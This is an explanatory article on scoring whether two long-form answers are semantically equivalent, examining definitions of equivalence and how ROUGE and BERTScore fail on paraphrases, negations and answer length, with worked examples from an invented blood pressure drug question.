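# Scoring Long Answers for Sameness of Meaning, and What Shortening Them First Costs

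## What it means for two long answers to say the same thing

Automatic answer comparison is the task of deciding by program whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. The program, called a scorer, takes the question and both answers and returns either a verdict (same or different) or a score, which an evaluator turns into a verdict by choosing a cut-off. Usually one text is the reference answer, which the evaluator takes as correct, and the other is the candidate answer, which is being tested. Comparing them is fairly easy when both are names or dates. It is harder with long-form answers, which run to several sentences or more and explain, qualify or give several points.

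An invented example shows the difficulty in miniature. The question is: what should a patient know about this blood pressure drug?

- **Reference:** "The drug lowers blood pressure in most adults, but it should not be taken during pregnancy."
- **Paraphrase:** "Most grown-ups see their readings fall on this medicine; pregnant women must avoid it."
- **Reversal:** "The drug lowers blood pressure in most adults, but it should be taken during pregnancy."

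The paraphrase is equivalent to the reference, although the two share almost no words. The reversal is not equivalent, although it omits only one of the reference's words, because that word is "not", the most important one for a pregnant patient. A scorer produces a false mismatch if it rejects the paraphrase and a false match if it accepts the reversal.

### What evaluators use the comparison for

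The most familiar use is grading, where an evaluator counts how many of a model's answers match the reference answers for a test. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same in the context of the question. A large language model used this way is called an LLM judge.

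An evaluator can check consistency without a reference answer by putting the same question to a model several times, or in several wordings, and comparing the answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports such a check on 13 models, which gave conflicting answers to reworded questions even with no randomness in how they generated text. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) used an LLM judge to decide whether answers to reworded queries, including long-form answers, carried the same core information. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) measured how unsure a model is by drawing ten answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. On a set of trivia questions, the ten answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got the question right.

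Anyone testing a detector of false answers also needs thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and usually gets the marks from a scorer. Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer right when its ROUGE-L score, which depends on shared word sequences, exceeded 0.3. They found that their results held under other criteria, but the choice of scorer can change a result. In one comparison in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the same detector, tested on the same answers, scored 0.852 when the marks came from ROUGE and 0.584 when they came from an LLM judge, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

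### Same content, or at least as good

Two answers are semantically equivalent when they give the person asking the question the same relevant information, whatever the wording. Equivalence therefore depends on the question. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about which types of teachers are retiring the most, where the reference answer is "secondary school teachers" and the candidate is "secondary school". These are equivalent because anyone who asked about teachers will fill in the missing word, but they would not be if the question were about schools. Similarly, "readings" in the drug paraphrase means blood pressure only because the question is about a blood pressure drug. "Must avoid" is arguably stronger than "should not", but a pregnant patient learns the same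 thing from both.

There are two ways to make the definition precise. The symmetric one requires both answers to have the same content. Kuhn and colleagues defined it using entailment, where one text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. On this account, two answers mean the same if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" alone entails nothing about France, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it sorts any set of answers into groups that don't overlap, and a program can place a new answer by comparing it with one member of each group.

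Bulian and colleagues chose a one-way relation instead. A candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions, both judged in light of the question and the source passage:

1. It contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains, and leaves none of it out.
2. It adds nothing misleading, and no excessive padding.

The team wanted the asymmetry because a candidate can improve on its reference. When asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, a system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication"; the reference had only "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted the longer answer. If the roles were swapped, the shorter answer would fail for leaving something out. One-way scoring therefore requires specifying which text is the reference. Because people interpret "equivalence" differently, the team left the word out of the raters'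 instructions and asked whether the second answer would tell the asker at least as much as the first. The raters agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84), though on short answers only.

Grading calls for the one-way relation, because an answer shouldn't lose marks for including correct information that the answer key lacks. Consistency checks usually call for the symmetric relation, because neither answer serves as the reference.

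Published instructions for LLM judges differ mostly in how they treat missing and added material. *Judging the Judges* (2024) counts "December" as wrong when the reference is "December 20", but counts "December 20, in Paris" as right as long as the extra part is not incorrect. The prompt in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) also allows added material, but counts only the loss of essential information against a candidate. *FactCorrector* (2026) is stricter: "She bought a car yesterday" does not match "She bought a red car yesterday".

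Other researchers have instead loosened the test. In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) merge several sampled answers from one model into a single text. They told their judge to treat two passages as equivalent whenever the information in one is a subset of the information in the other. *BALAR* (2026) requires entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither. Farquhar and colleagues fell back on the same test as *BALAR* for claims taken from paragraph-length biographies, because the small entailment model they used there tended to miss true entailments.

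The drug question shows how far apart these rules are. Suppose one candidate stops after "adults" and so leaves out the pregnancy warning. Another repeats the whole reference and adds, correctly, that the drug can cause dizziness. Applied as written, the rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | Warning left out | Dizziness added |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions (Kuhn and colleagues) | different | different |
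| At least as good as the reference (Bulian and colleagues) | not acceptable | acceptable |
| *Judging the Judges* | wrong | right |
| *FactCorrector* | different | different, if dizziness counts as critical |
| Subset counts as equivalent (Ghosh and colleagues) | same | same |
| Entailment in one direction, no contradiction (*BALAR*) | same | same |

The last two rules would be a bad way to grade medical advice, but they make more sense in their original settings. Ghosh and colleagues were grouping stretches of text that fell between passages common to all the sampled answers. The *BALAR* test is for puzzles with a hidden explanation, where a partial match often means the answer is correct but leaves out some minor details.

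A less obvious weakness of entailment in one direction is that it can pass a candidate that claims more than the reference supports. If a candidate repeats the drug reference but changes "most adults" to "all adults", it entails the reference and does not contradict it, so the pair passes. Ghosh and colleagues guarded against this by listing a "most experts" and "all experts" pair in their prompt as an example of non-equivalence. The looser relation is also not transitive. "1998" matches both "3 March 1998" and "1 October 1998", which do not match each other, so a program can no longer place an answer by checking one member of each group.

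Scoring on a scale still leaves the choice of which answers count as the same. *SAGE-QA* (2026) assigns 1.00 for mutual equivalence with no material omission or addition, and 0.80 to 0.94 for substantial overlap with a meaningful omission or addition. The drug answer without its pregnancy warning could score in the lower range, and whether it passes would then depend on the cut-off.

### Equivalence, correctness and preference

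Whether two answers are equivalent is a separate question from whether either is true. If the reference is wrong, an equivalent candidate is wrong too. A candidate can also be right without matching the reference, because many questions have more than one good answer. Grading instructions sometimes fail to separate equivalence from correctness. The prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) lets the judge accept a candidate that either conveys the reference's information or is an equally valid factual answer. That may be sensible for estimating accuracy, but a pass under such a prompt does not show that the two answers match.

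In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) treated the questions separately in a small pilot on models that had to answer from supplied material. The pilot counted a claim as an addition if the material did not support it, even when the claim was true.

Preferring one answer to another is also different from judging whether they mean the same thing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts in seven fields to pick the better of two long answers. The experts considered completeness, factual accuracy and how easy an answer was to follow, and they often disagreed. Two equivalent answers can differ a good deal in readability, so a clear preference for one does not show that their content differs. The same limit applies to the 1.3 million preference judgments that Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*,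 gathered from existing datasets.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring equivalence. Annotators saw a reference and chose which of two answers covered more of the reference's key information, or declared a tie. But tied answers can still differ in meaning. An answer that mentions only the drop in blood pressure and one that mentions only the pregnancy warning might each cover half of the drug reference while having no point in common.

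### Why length makes it harder

Bulian and colleagues limited their work to short answers and warned that equivalence between long ones "could be harder to determine". One reason is that long answers can partly agree. When Farquhar and colleagues had a model regenerate sentences of a biography, one version would describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. Such sentences can all be true and consistent with each other but give different information. A single verdict has to cover every point, though some points matter more than others. Three extra sentences on how the drug relaxes blood vessels would change little for the patient, but a missing "not" would change the advice.

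Much of a long answer is also optional. Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, sorted the sentences of 640 long-form answers, typically five or six sentences each, into six roles:

- the summary of the answer
- further answer sentences that explain or elaborate on it
- examples
- auxiliary information, which the question did not ask for
- sentences that organise the text
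- miscellaneous remarks, such as the limits of the answer or where it came from

Around half of the sentences did something other than answer the question directly. Auxiliary information alone, which a writer can delete without affecting the answer, made up 18% of sentences in answers from a Reddit forum and 39% in paragraphs from Wikipedia. Strict two-way entailment treats two answers as different if either contains a background fact that the other lacks, so it would reject most pairs of such answers that a reader would call the same. A usable definition has to consider only *relevant* information, and someone has to decide what is relevant.

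People do not decide this reliably. The linguistics students who assigned the roles reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, which is moderate agreement, and they often disagreed over whether a sentence was part of the answer or auxiliary. This is well below the 0.84 for short answers, but the gap is only suggestive because the tasks and statistics differ.

Hedges and conditions cause trouble because they are small and easy to drop. In Mohammadi's pilot, models turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a statement that the required score is 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" into "No". Such strengthened answers were the hardest to mark. The LLM judge and Mohammadi agreed on 28 of 30 parts of answers when there was no separate verdict for added claims. With that verdict in place, they agreed on only 18 of 30 in a new sample and, with clearer rules, on 20 of 30 in a third. These samples are small,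 and Mohammadi was the only human labeller and also wrote the rules. Of the ten disagreements in the third sample, three were strengthened answers that the judge had missed, and three were close paraphrases that Mohammadi had flagged by mistake.

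## How ROUGE scores shared words, and where it goes wrong

ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words, or sequences of words, that two texts share. In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) wanted a faster substitute for human judges of summaries, who would need more than 3,000 hours for even a simple marking of a large summary competition. Lin tested ROUGE by comparing each system's average score, often over hundreds of summaries, with its average mark from human judges. An average can be informative even when many individual scores are inaccurate, because some of the errors cancel out. Deciding whether one answer matches one reference is harder, and Lin did not test ROUGE on that task.

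### From shared words to a score

The simplest version, ROUGE-1, works on single words:

1. The program usually removes punctuation and capital letters. It then counts the words in the reference (m) and in the candidate (n).
2. It counts the words that the two texts share (c). A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts once.
3. It divides c by n to get precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. It divides c by m to get recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate.
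4. It combines the two into F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Substituting c/n and c/m into the last formula gives F1 = 2c / (m + n), so the score depends only on the number of shared words and the lengths of the two texts.

Lin originally defined ROUGE-1 as recall alone. That suited the summary competitions, where each task set a length of about 10, 50, 100, 200 or 400 words, so no system could gain much recall by writing more. Answers to questions have no set length, so evaluators tend to use F1, which penalizes extra words.

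ROUGE-2 applies the same method to pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. To find it, a program fills in a grid with one row for each reference word and one column for each candidate word. Where the two words match, it writes one more than the number diagonally above and to the left. Where they differ, it copies the larger of the numbers above and to the left. The last cell holds the length that replaces c in the formulas.

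Lin's example shows how accounting for word order changes the score. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three of its four words with the reference, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75 for both. ROUGE-L is 0.75 for the first but 0.5 for the second, because only "the gunman" is in the same order as in the reference.

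For texts of several sentences, Lin defined a variant of ROUGE-L that compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts each reference word that belongs to any of the matches. The order of the sentences therefore doesn't affect the score. Treating each text as one long string can give a different score for the same two answers, so an evaluator who reports ROUGE-L for long answers should say which variant they used.

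### Two wrong verdicts on the drug question

The reversal in the drug example has 15 words, and all of them occur in the 16-word reference. Its precision is 15/15 and its recall is 15/16, so its F1 is 30/31, or 0.97. The paraphrase also has 15 words, if the program splits "grown-ups" at the hyphen. It shares only "most" and "it" with the reference, so its F1 is 4/31, or 0.13. In both cases the shared words are in the same order as in the reference, so ROUGE-L gives the same scores as ROUGE-1.

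With the common pass mark of 0.3, an evaluator would wrongly accept the reversal and wrongly reject the paraphrase. Moving the pass mark cannot fix this. The reversal has the higher score, so any mark low enough to pass the paraphrase also passes the reversal.

Other variations on the drug reference do little better. In the table, "acceptable" means at least as good as the reference for someone asking the question.

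| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.13 | 0.13 | yes |
| Reversal ("not" deleted) | 0.97 | 0.97 | no |
| "Most adults" changed to "all adults" | 0.94 | 0.94 | no |
| Pregnancy warning left out | 0.67 | 0.67 | no |
| "It can also cause dizziness" added | 0.86 | 0.86 | yes |
| Halves swapped: "It should not be taken during pregnancy, but the drug lowers blood pressure in most adults" | 1.00 | 0.50 | yes |

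All three unacceptable answers pass at a threshold of 0.3, and the only answer that fails is a correct one. The last row also shows a drawback of scoring word order, since swapping the two halves of the answer changes nothing for the patient but cuts ROUGE-L in half. Deleting "not" lowers it by 0.03. Using word pairs does not help much either, since ROUGE-2 is 0.90 for the reversal and zero for the paraphrase.

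Small changes of this kind become harder to detect as answers get longer. Deleting one word from an answer of m words gives an F1 of 2(m − 1)/(2m − 1), so in a 100-word answer the missing "not" lowers the F1 by only 0.005.

Supplying more references would only partly help. Lin's package allows several and keeps the score for the closest, so if an evaluator added the paraphrase as a second reference, candidates with similar wording would pass. But a long answer can be worded well in far too many ways to list, and more references would not stop the reversal from passing.

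### Long answers against short references

A correct answer can also fail because it is much longer than its reference. Suppose a candidate contains every word of the reference, in order, plus other words. Then c equals m, and F1 = 2m / (m + n), which falls below 0.3 once the candidate is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference.

For a five-word reference, the limit falls between 28 and 29 words. Suppose the question is how to take the drug and the reference is "Once a day, with food". This invented candidate has 29 words:

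"Take it once a day with food, ideally at about the same time each morning, and if you miss a dose, skip it rather than doubling the next one."

It contains the whole reference, but its F1 is 10/34, or 0.29, and it fails. Without the word "about" it would pass.

In a real case from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a 12-word sentence that named the author and gave 1813 as the date of publication. The reference was "1813", so the formula gives 2/13, or 0.15. Penalising correct but wordy answers was the most frequent error that the paper found in ROUGE. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. This is almost unavoidable, because references in question sets of this kind are mostly names, dates and short phrases. One hundred tokens is roughly 75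 words, and a 75-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 14 words.

For a reference of m words and a pass mark of t, the longest answer that can pass has m(2 − t)/t words. A mark of 0.5 therefore fails any answer more than three times as long as the reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, looked for the marks that best reproduced a person's verdicts on whether 900 answers from three small models were factually correct. The references were short, and the best ROUGE-L marks for the three models were 0.07, 0.06 and 0.03. The lowest was for the model that wrote the longest answers.

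With a pass mark of 0.03, an answer can be about 65 times as long as its reference and still pass, but so can almost any answer that shares a word with the reference. At that mark, 83 of the 89 remaining errors were false answers that passed. A pass mark that suits one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) also found that ROUGE-L's agreement with human verdicts depended heavily on the pass mark.

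Going back to recall alone would remove the penalty for length, because recall is 1 for any candidate that contains the whole reference. But an answer listing every year from 1800 to 1820 would then get full marks on *Pride and Prejudice*, and the drug reversal would still score 15/16.

### Why longer answers gained on ELI5

When the references are long too, extra words can raise the score. The best-known evidence comes from Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They studied ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question had about 12 human answers, and the benchmark scored a candidate against the closest one. The team had built the system at the top of the public leaderboard, and compared its ROUGE-L score with those of texts that made no attempt to answer the question. These are the results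 on the validation questions, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an existing system | 16.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, an existing system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| The team's own system | 24.4 |

Copying the question as the answer got a higher ROUGE score than both existing systems and came close to the human answers. But on the separate test questions, copying scored 16.9, while the two systems scored 14.1 and 17.4. For one question about shielding electronics, a random answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, higher than a human answer at 18.6. The team's own system also scored higher than the human answers, but when people saw both, they chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

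ROUGE only partly explains the human answers' low scores, since people on the forum can read earlier answers and may choose to add something different. Even the closest pair of human answers to each question averaged only 26.2, below the usual pass mark. Text with no answer in it scored about as high, which is more damaging to ROUGE. These systems are old, but their quality does not affect this result, because no system wrote the copied questions or the human answers.

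Krishna and colleagues also shortened their system's answers to see how much the score depended on length. The full answers averaged 187 tokens and scored 24.4. When they kept only the first tenth of each answer, about 18 tokens, the score fell to 17.4. Repeating that tenth until it reached the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so most of the full answers' advantage came from having more distinct words.

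The F1 formula shows why extra words can help against a paragraph-length reference but hurt against a short one. Suppose a candidate grows by k words, and h of them match reference words that had no match before. F1 rises if h/k is greater than c/(m + n), which is half the current F1. At a score of 0.20, the candidate gains if more than one extra word in ten finds a new match. A paragraph-length reference has many unmatched words left, including common ones such as "the" and "of", so even irrelevant text can raise the score. (For ROUGE-L, the new matches must also fit the word order.) The gain shrinks as the unmatched words run out. For example, the first half of each ELI5 answer already scored 23.4. If the candidate already contains all of a five-word reference, no extra word can find a new match, so each one lowers the score.

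Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, found a similar effect in summaries. They scored each machine-written summary against the reference for a randomly chosen article, which removed any link between length and quality. Longer summaries still tended to score higher. Their model predicted that ROUGE-L would rise by 0.16 to 0.61 points out of 100 for every ten percentiles of length, depending on the dataset. The effect is small, but it is unrelated to the summaries' content. Guo and Vosoughi proposed a correction that estimates how much of a score is due to length and removes part of it. This may make a ranking of systems fairer, but it cannot distinguish the drug reference from its reversal, which differ in length by one word.

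### Where ROUGE is still serviceable

ROUGE works best when answers are short and follow the same format as the references. If the answer and the reference are each a bare name or number, a correct answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the pass mark hardly matters.

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the format matters. On a set of real search queries, the researchers asked two models to answer as briefly as possible, either with no examples or after five examples of bare answers such as "Paris" and "Seven". They then computed each model's accuracy twice, once with ROUGE-L at a pass mark of 0.3 and once with an LLM judge:

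| Model and prompt | Accuracy by ROUGE-L | Accuracy by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |

With the five examples, ROUGE and the judge almost agree on Llama's overall accuracy. The examples narrowed the gap for Mistral, but its accuracy by ROUGE was still far too low. Asking for brevity is therefore not enough, and an evaluator should check that the answers really are brief. Errors can also cancel out, so similar totals don't show that the two methods agree on each answer. On another question set, Llama with examples got 22.0% by ROUGE and 18.3% by the judge, so ROUGE must have passed some answers that the judge rejected.

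Short answers can still produce errors of both kinds. The paper cites a question about the number of episodes in a television season, where the model's answer was "23 episodes" and the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. Removing the unit from both texts would fix that case, but it would not help when a question asks what a topographic map shows and the two answers are "elevation" and "relief". These share no words and score zero, although the paper counts them as equivalent in context.

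### Current use

Evaluators still report ROUGE for long answers. In the 2026 LongEval task, teams' systems answered scientific questions using ten supplied papers per question, and the organisers compared the answers with hidden references. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) lists the headline measures as ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026), also from the task, lists ROUGE-L F1 as a primary measure.

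Of the five systems that Michaels and Johnson compared, GPT-5.5 had the highest average ROUGE-L score, at 0.188, which is well below 0.3. That mark did not apply, because the organisers were scoring systems rather than passing or failing single answers. The ranking depended on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.169 on ROUGE-L but led GPT-5.5 by 0.443 to 0.308 on nugget coverage, which measures how many of the expected key facts an answer contains.

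Researchers also still use ROUGE when studying how to detect false answers. Valjakka and colleagues list four papers from 2024 that used ROUGE-L to mark answers right or wrong. One set the pass mark at 0.3 and the other three used 0.5 in their main tests, so a correct answer four times as long as its reference could pass in the first paper and fail in the others.

*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports official results from a shared task at TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. This task scores answers differently, by their coverage of nuggets and rubric items, and a language model decides whether each answer supports each item. The scores therefore don't depend on exact wording, but longer answers to the same question still tended to score higher. The average rank correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 in one batch of questions and 0.72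 in another, where the evaluation was fully automatic. The paper cautions that length varied along with system design, so the correlation does not show that length alone raised the scores.

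## How BERTScore compares word embeddings, and where it goes wrong

ROUGE gives no credit for matching "adults" with "grown-ups", because the words are different. BERTScore replaces the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity, so a synonym can score nearly as high as an identical word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it to compare machine translations and image captions with human-written references, and most of these texts are a single sentence.

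### From embeddings to a score

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word or text. Older methods gave each word one fixed list. BERT, the language model that BERTScore is named after, produces contextual embeddings, which also depend on the surrounding words, so "readings" gets a different list in a sentence about blood pressure than in one about poetry.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, point in the same direction. A program multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity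 is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings often have 768 or 1,024 numbers.

BERTScore then works as follows:

1. The program splits both texts into tokens and runs each text through the model separately, which gives one embedding per token.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token.
3. For each reference token, it keeps the highest of these similarities. Their average is recall.
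4. It does the same for each candidate token. That average is precision.
5. It combines the two into F1, as ROUGE does.

For reference tokens x₁ to xₘ and candidate tokens y₁ to yₙ, the formulas are:

- Recall: R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- Precision: P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

BERTScore matches tokens greedily. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token has already been paired with another, which ROUGE does not allow.

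### Credit for paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues use the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. The ROUGE-1 formula gives "people like visiting places abroad" a score of 0.44 and the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", only 0.25. BERTScore can match "imported cars" with "foreign cars", whereas ROUGE-1 counts only the shared word "cars".

The team also ranked 560 machine translations from most to least similar to their references. They did this by human score, by BERTScore, and by BLEU, a word-overlap score common in translation. These are some of the pairs on which the rankings differed most:

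| Reference | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to cut up to 30,000 jobs" | "will reduce jobs up to 30.000" | 119 | 39 | 441 |
| "outlets across the country" | "stores nationwide" | 38 | 125 | 530 |
| "the majority of staff are men" | "the men predominate among the staff" | 77 | 525 | 553 |
| "5ft 11in tall" | "1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |
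| "the German language" | "English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "On Monday night" | "in the night of Tuesday" | 413 | 135 | 55 |

BERTScore ranked the first two paraphrases highly and BLEU did not. Neither gave a high rank to the looser paraphrase about staff or the conversion of units. In the last two rows, BERTScore placed a translation that named the wrong language and another that named the wrong day among the closest quarter. The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate disagreements, so they do not show how common each error is.

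BERTScore also handles reordered words better than ROUGE. One of the team's tests used pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which have the same words but different meanings. Each metric was judged by how often it scored a true paraphrase above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. ROUGE-L fell from 0.740 on ordinary question pairs to 0.536 on the reordered ones, while BERTScore fell only from 0.761 to 0.685. Contextual embeddings help because "Florida" gets a somewhat different embedding as a destination than as a starting point.

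### Model, scale and length limit

BERTScore can use almost any model that produces contextual embeddings, and the software's page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, lists about 130 supported models. The default for English is RoBERTa-large, but the page recommends a larger model, DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, for closer agreement with human judges. The score also depends on which layer the embeddings come from, because these models compute new embeddings at each layer. Zhang and colleagues found that middle layers generally worked best, and they chose layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large by comparing scores with human ratings of translations. Scores from different models or layers are not comparable, so the page advises researchers to report the code that records their settings.

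Raw scores also fall in a narrow range, often between 0.85 and 0.95 with RoBERTa-large, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the software's developers. The developers therefore offer a rescaled score, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. On one set of translations, rescaling turned an average of 0.9311 into 0.5758, which implies that b is about 0.84. Rescaling makes the differences between scores about six times as large but keeps the scores in the same order.

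A rescaled score of zero means that two texts are about as similar as random sentences, not that they disagree. Two contradictory answers about the same drug will normally score well above zero because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

Long answers can also exceed the model's input limit. With BERT and RoBERTa, the software cuts off each text after 510 tokens, or roughly 380 words. If a 600-word answer gives the pregnancy warning in its last paragraph, the warning has no effect on the score. Lightning AI's implementation, *BERT Score*, defaults to a limit of 512 tokens and no rescaling. Models that accept longer inputs avoid the cut. For example, *CiteFix* (2025) used Longformer to compare single claims with retrieved documents. It averaged only over the claim's tokens, so the document's other content did not lower the score.

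### How a missing "not" disappears

Even when both answers fit, averaging can hide a reversal. In the drug example, assume for simplicity that each word is one token, and suppose the following invented similarities. The 15 words that appear in both the reference and its reversal match at 0.95, slightly below 1 because their context has changed, and the best match for the reference's "not" scores 0.60.

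- Recall is (15 × 0.95 + 0.60)/16 = 0.928.
- Precision is 0.95, because every word of the reversal has a good match.
- F1 is about 0.94.

If the correct paraphrase had an average similarity of 0.85 in both directions (also invented), its F1 would be 0.85. That is much higher than its ROUGE score of 0.13 but still below the reversal's score. As with ROUGE, any pass mark low enough for the paraphrase would also let the reversal pass.

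The missing word has even less effect in a longer answer. Its best match scores 0.60 instead of 0.95, and this difference of 0.35 lowers recall by 0.35/16, or 0.022, in the short answer. In a 300-token answer, it lowers recall by 0.35/300, or about 0.001, and F1 by about half as much because precision doesn't change. Replacing three words with harmless synonyms that match at 0.80 would lower the score more.

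Greedy matching can shrink the penalty further, because a long answer usually contains other negations and the unmatched "not" can pair with any of them, even one in a sentence about something else. Each added token also gives the reference's tokens another possible match, so generic text can raise recall without answering the question. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) reports a related problem in decoding language from brain recordings, where fixed outputs that didn't depend on the recordings still got non-trivial BERTScores.

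BERTScore's optional weighting, which gives rare tokens more influence, makes this problem worse. A token's weight is −log of the share of references that contain it. If "not" occurs in half of the references and a drug's name in one in a hundred, their weights are 0.69 and 4.61. When the references are paragraphs, nearly all of them may contain "not", which would bring the word's weight close to zero.

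### Negations, numbers, names and roles

Part of the difficulty comes from BERT's training, which involved predicting hidden words from their context. This tends to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. "Monday" and "Tuesday" fit almost all the same contexts, as do "German" and "English" or "20" and "200", but swapping them can make an answer wrong. When two people or places swap roles, every word still has an identical match in the other text, so only the small changes that context makes to the embeddings can lower the score.

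The model may also miss the effect of a word like "not". *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which BERT had to complete a sentence with the category that something belongs to. It gave the same category with and without "not" in the sentence.

In published tests, BERTScore penalizes reversed meaning very little. *LexFlip* (2026) changed the meaning of French legal sentences with small edits, such as deleting a negation, replacing "must" with "may" or multiplying an amount by ten. With a French model, BERTScore gave 1.000 to identical sentences, 0.982 to a sentence and its edited version, and 0.193 to a sentence and an unrelated statute. The edits therefore lowered the score by only about 2% of the gap between identical and unrelated sentences. The same edits lowered the score from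 an entailment model that checked both directions by 67% of its range, though that model often failed to give identical sentences a near-perfect score.

*MedMeta* (2026) tested longer and more natural text. Language models wrote conclusions for medical meta-analyses, either from the correct studies or from versions with negated findings, and BERTScore compared these conclusions with the published ones. Across six model set-ups, the average F1 was 0.835 to 0.855 with correct evidence and 0.840 to 0.845 with negated evidence. In four of the six, the conclusions from negated evidence scored slightly higher. The test is less controlled than *LexFlip* because a model might sometimes ignore false evidence, but the scores were not useful for detecting false conclusions.

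*FactSim* (2026) gives a small constructed example of four sentences, in which the first agrees in meaning with the third and the second with the fourth. BERTScore and ROUGE-1 both scored the wrong pairs higher, matching the first with the second and the third with the fourth, because of the negation and the sentence structure.

### One embedding for the whole text

A simpler method gives each answer a single embedding and takes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The model that produces these sentence embeddings is called a bi-encoder because it processes the texts separately. (A cross-encoder reads both texts together, usually after training on matched pairs.) The method suits large sets of answers because a program can compute each embedding once and reuse it in every comparison.

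For a single set of pairs, a bi-encoder saves little time over BERTScore. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) timed several methods on about 3,600 pairs of short answers without a graphics processor. Word-overlap scores took about 10 seconds, the bi-encoder 2 minutes, BERTScore 3 minutes and a cross-encoder 10 minutes.

A single embedding has to represent every point in the answer, and an evaluator cannot inspect which words failed to match. Sentence embeddings are also weak on the same small edits. Anschütz and colleagues tested an ordinary sentence-embedding model, then retrained it on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, mostly negations and paraphrases. A higher number in this table means that the change lowered the similarity more:

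| Change to the candidate | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an unrelated text | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Negated | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Retraining made the model much more sensitive to negation, barely improved its sensitivity to numbers, and reduced its sensitivity to changed names. Its average score on search tasks also fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Insensitivity to negation therefore depends partly on training, but training a model on one type of error may not help it detect others.

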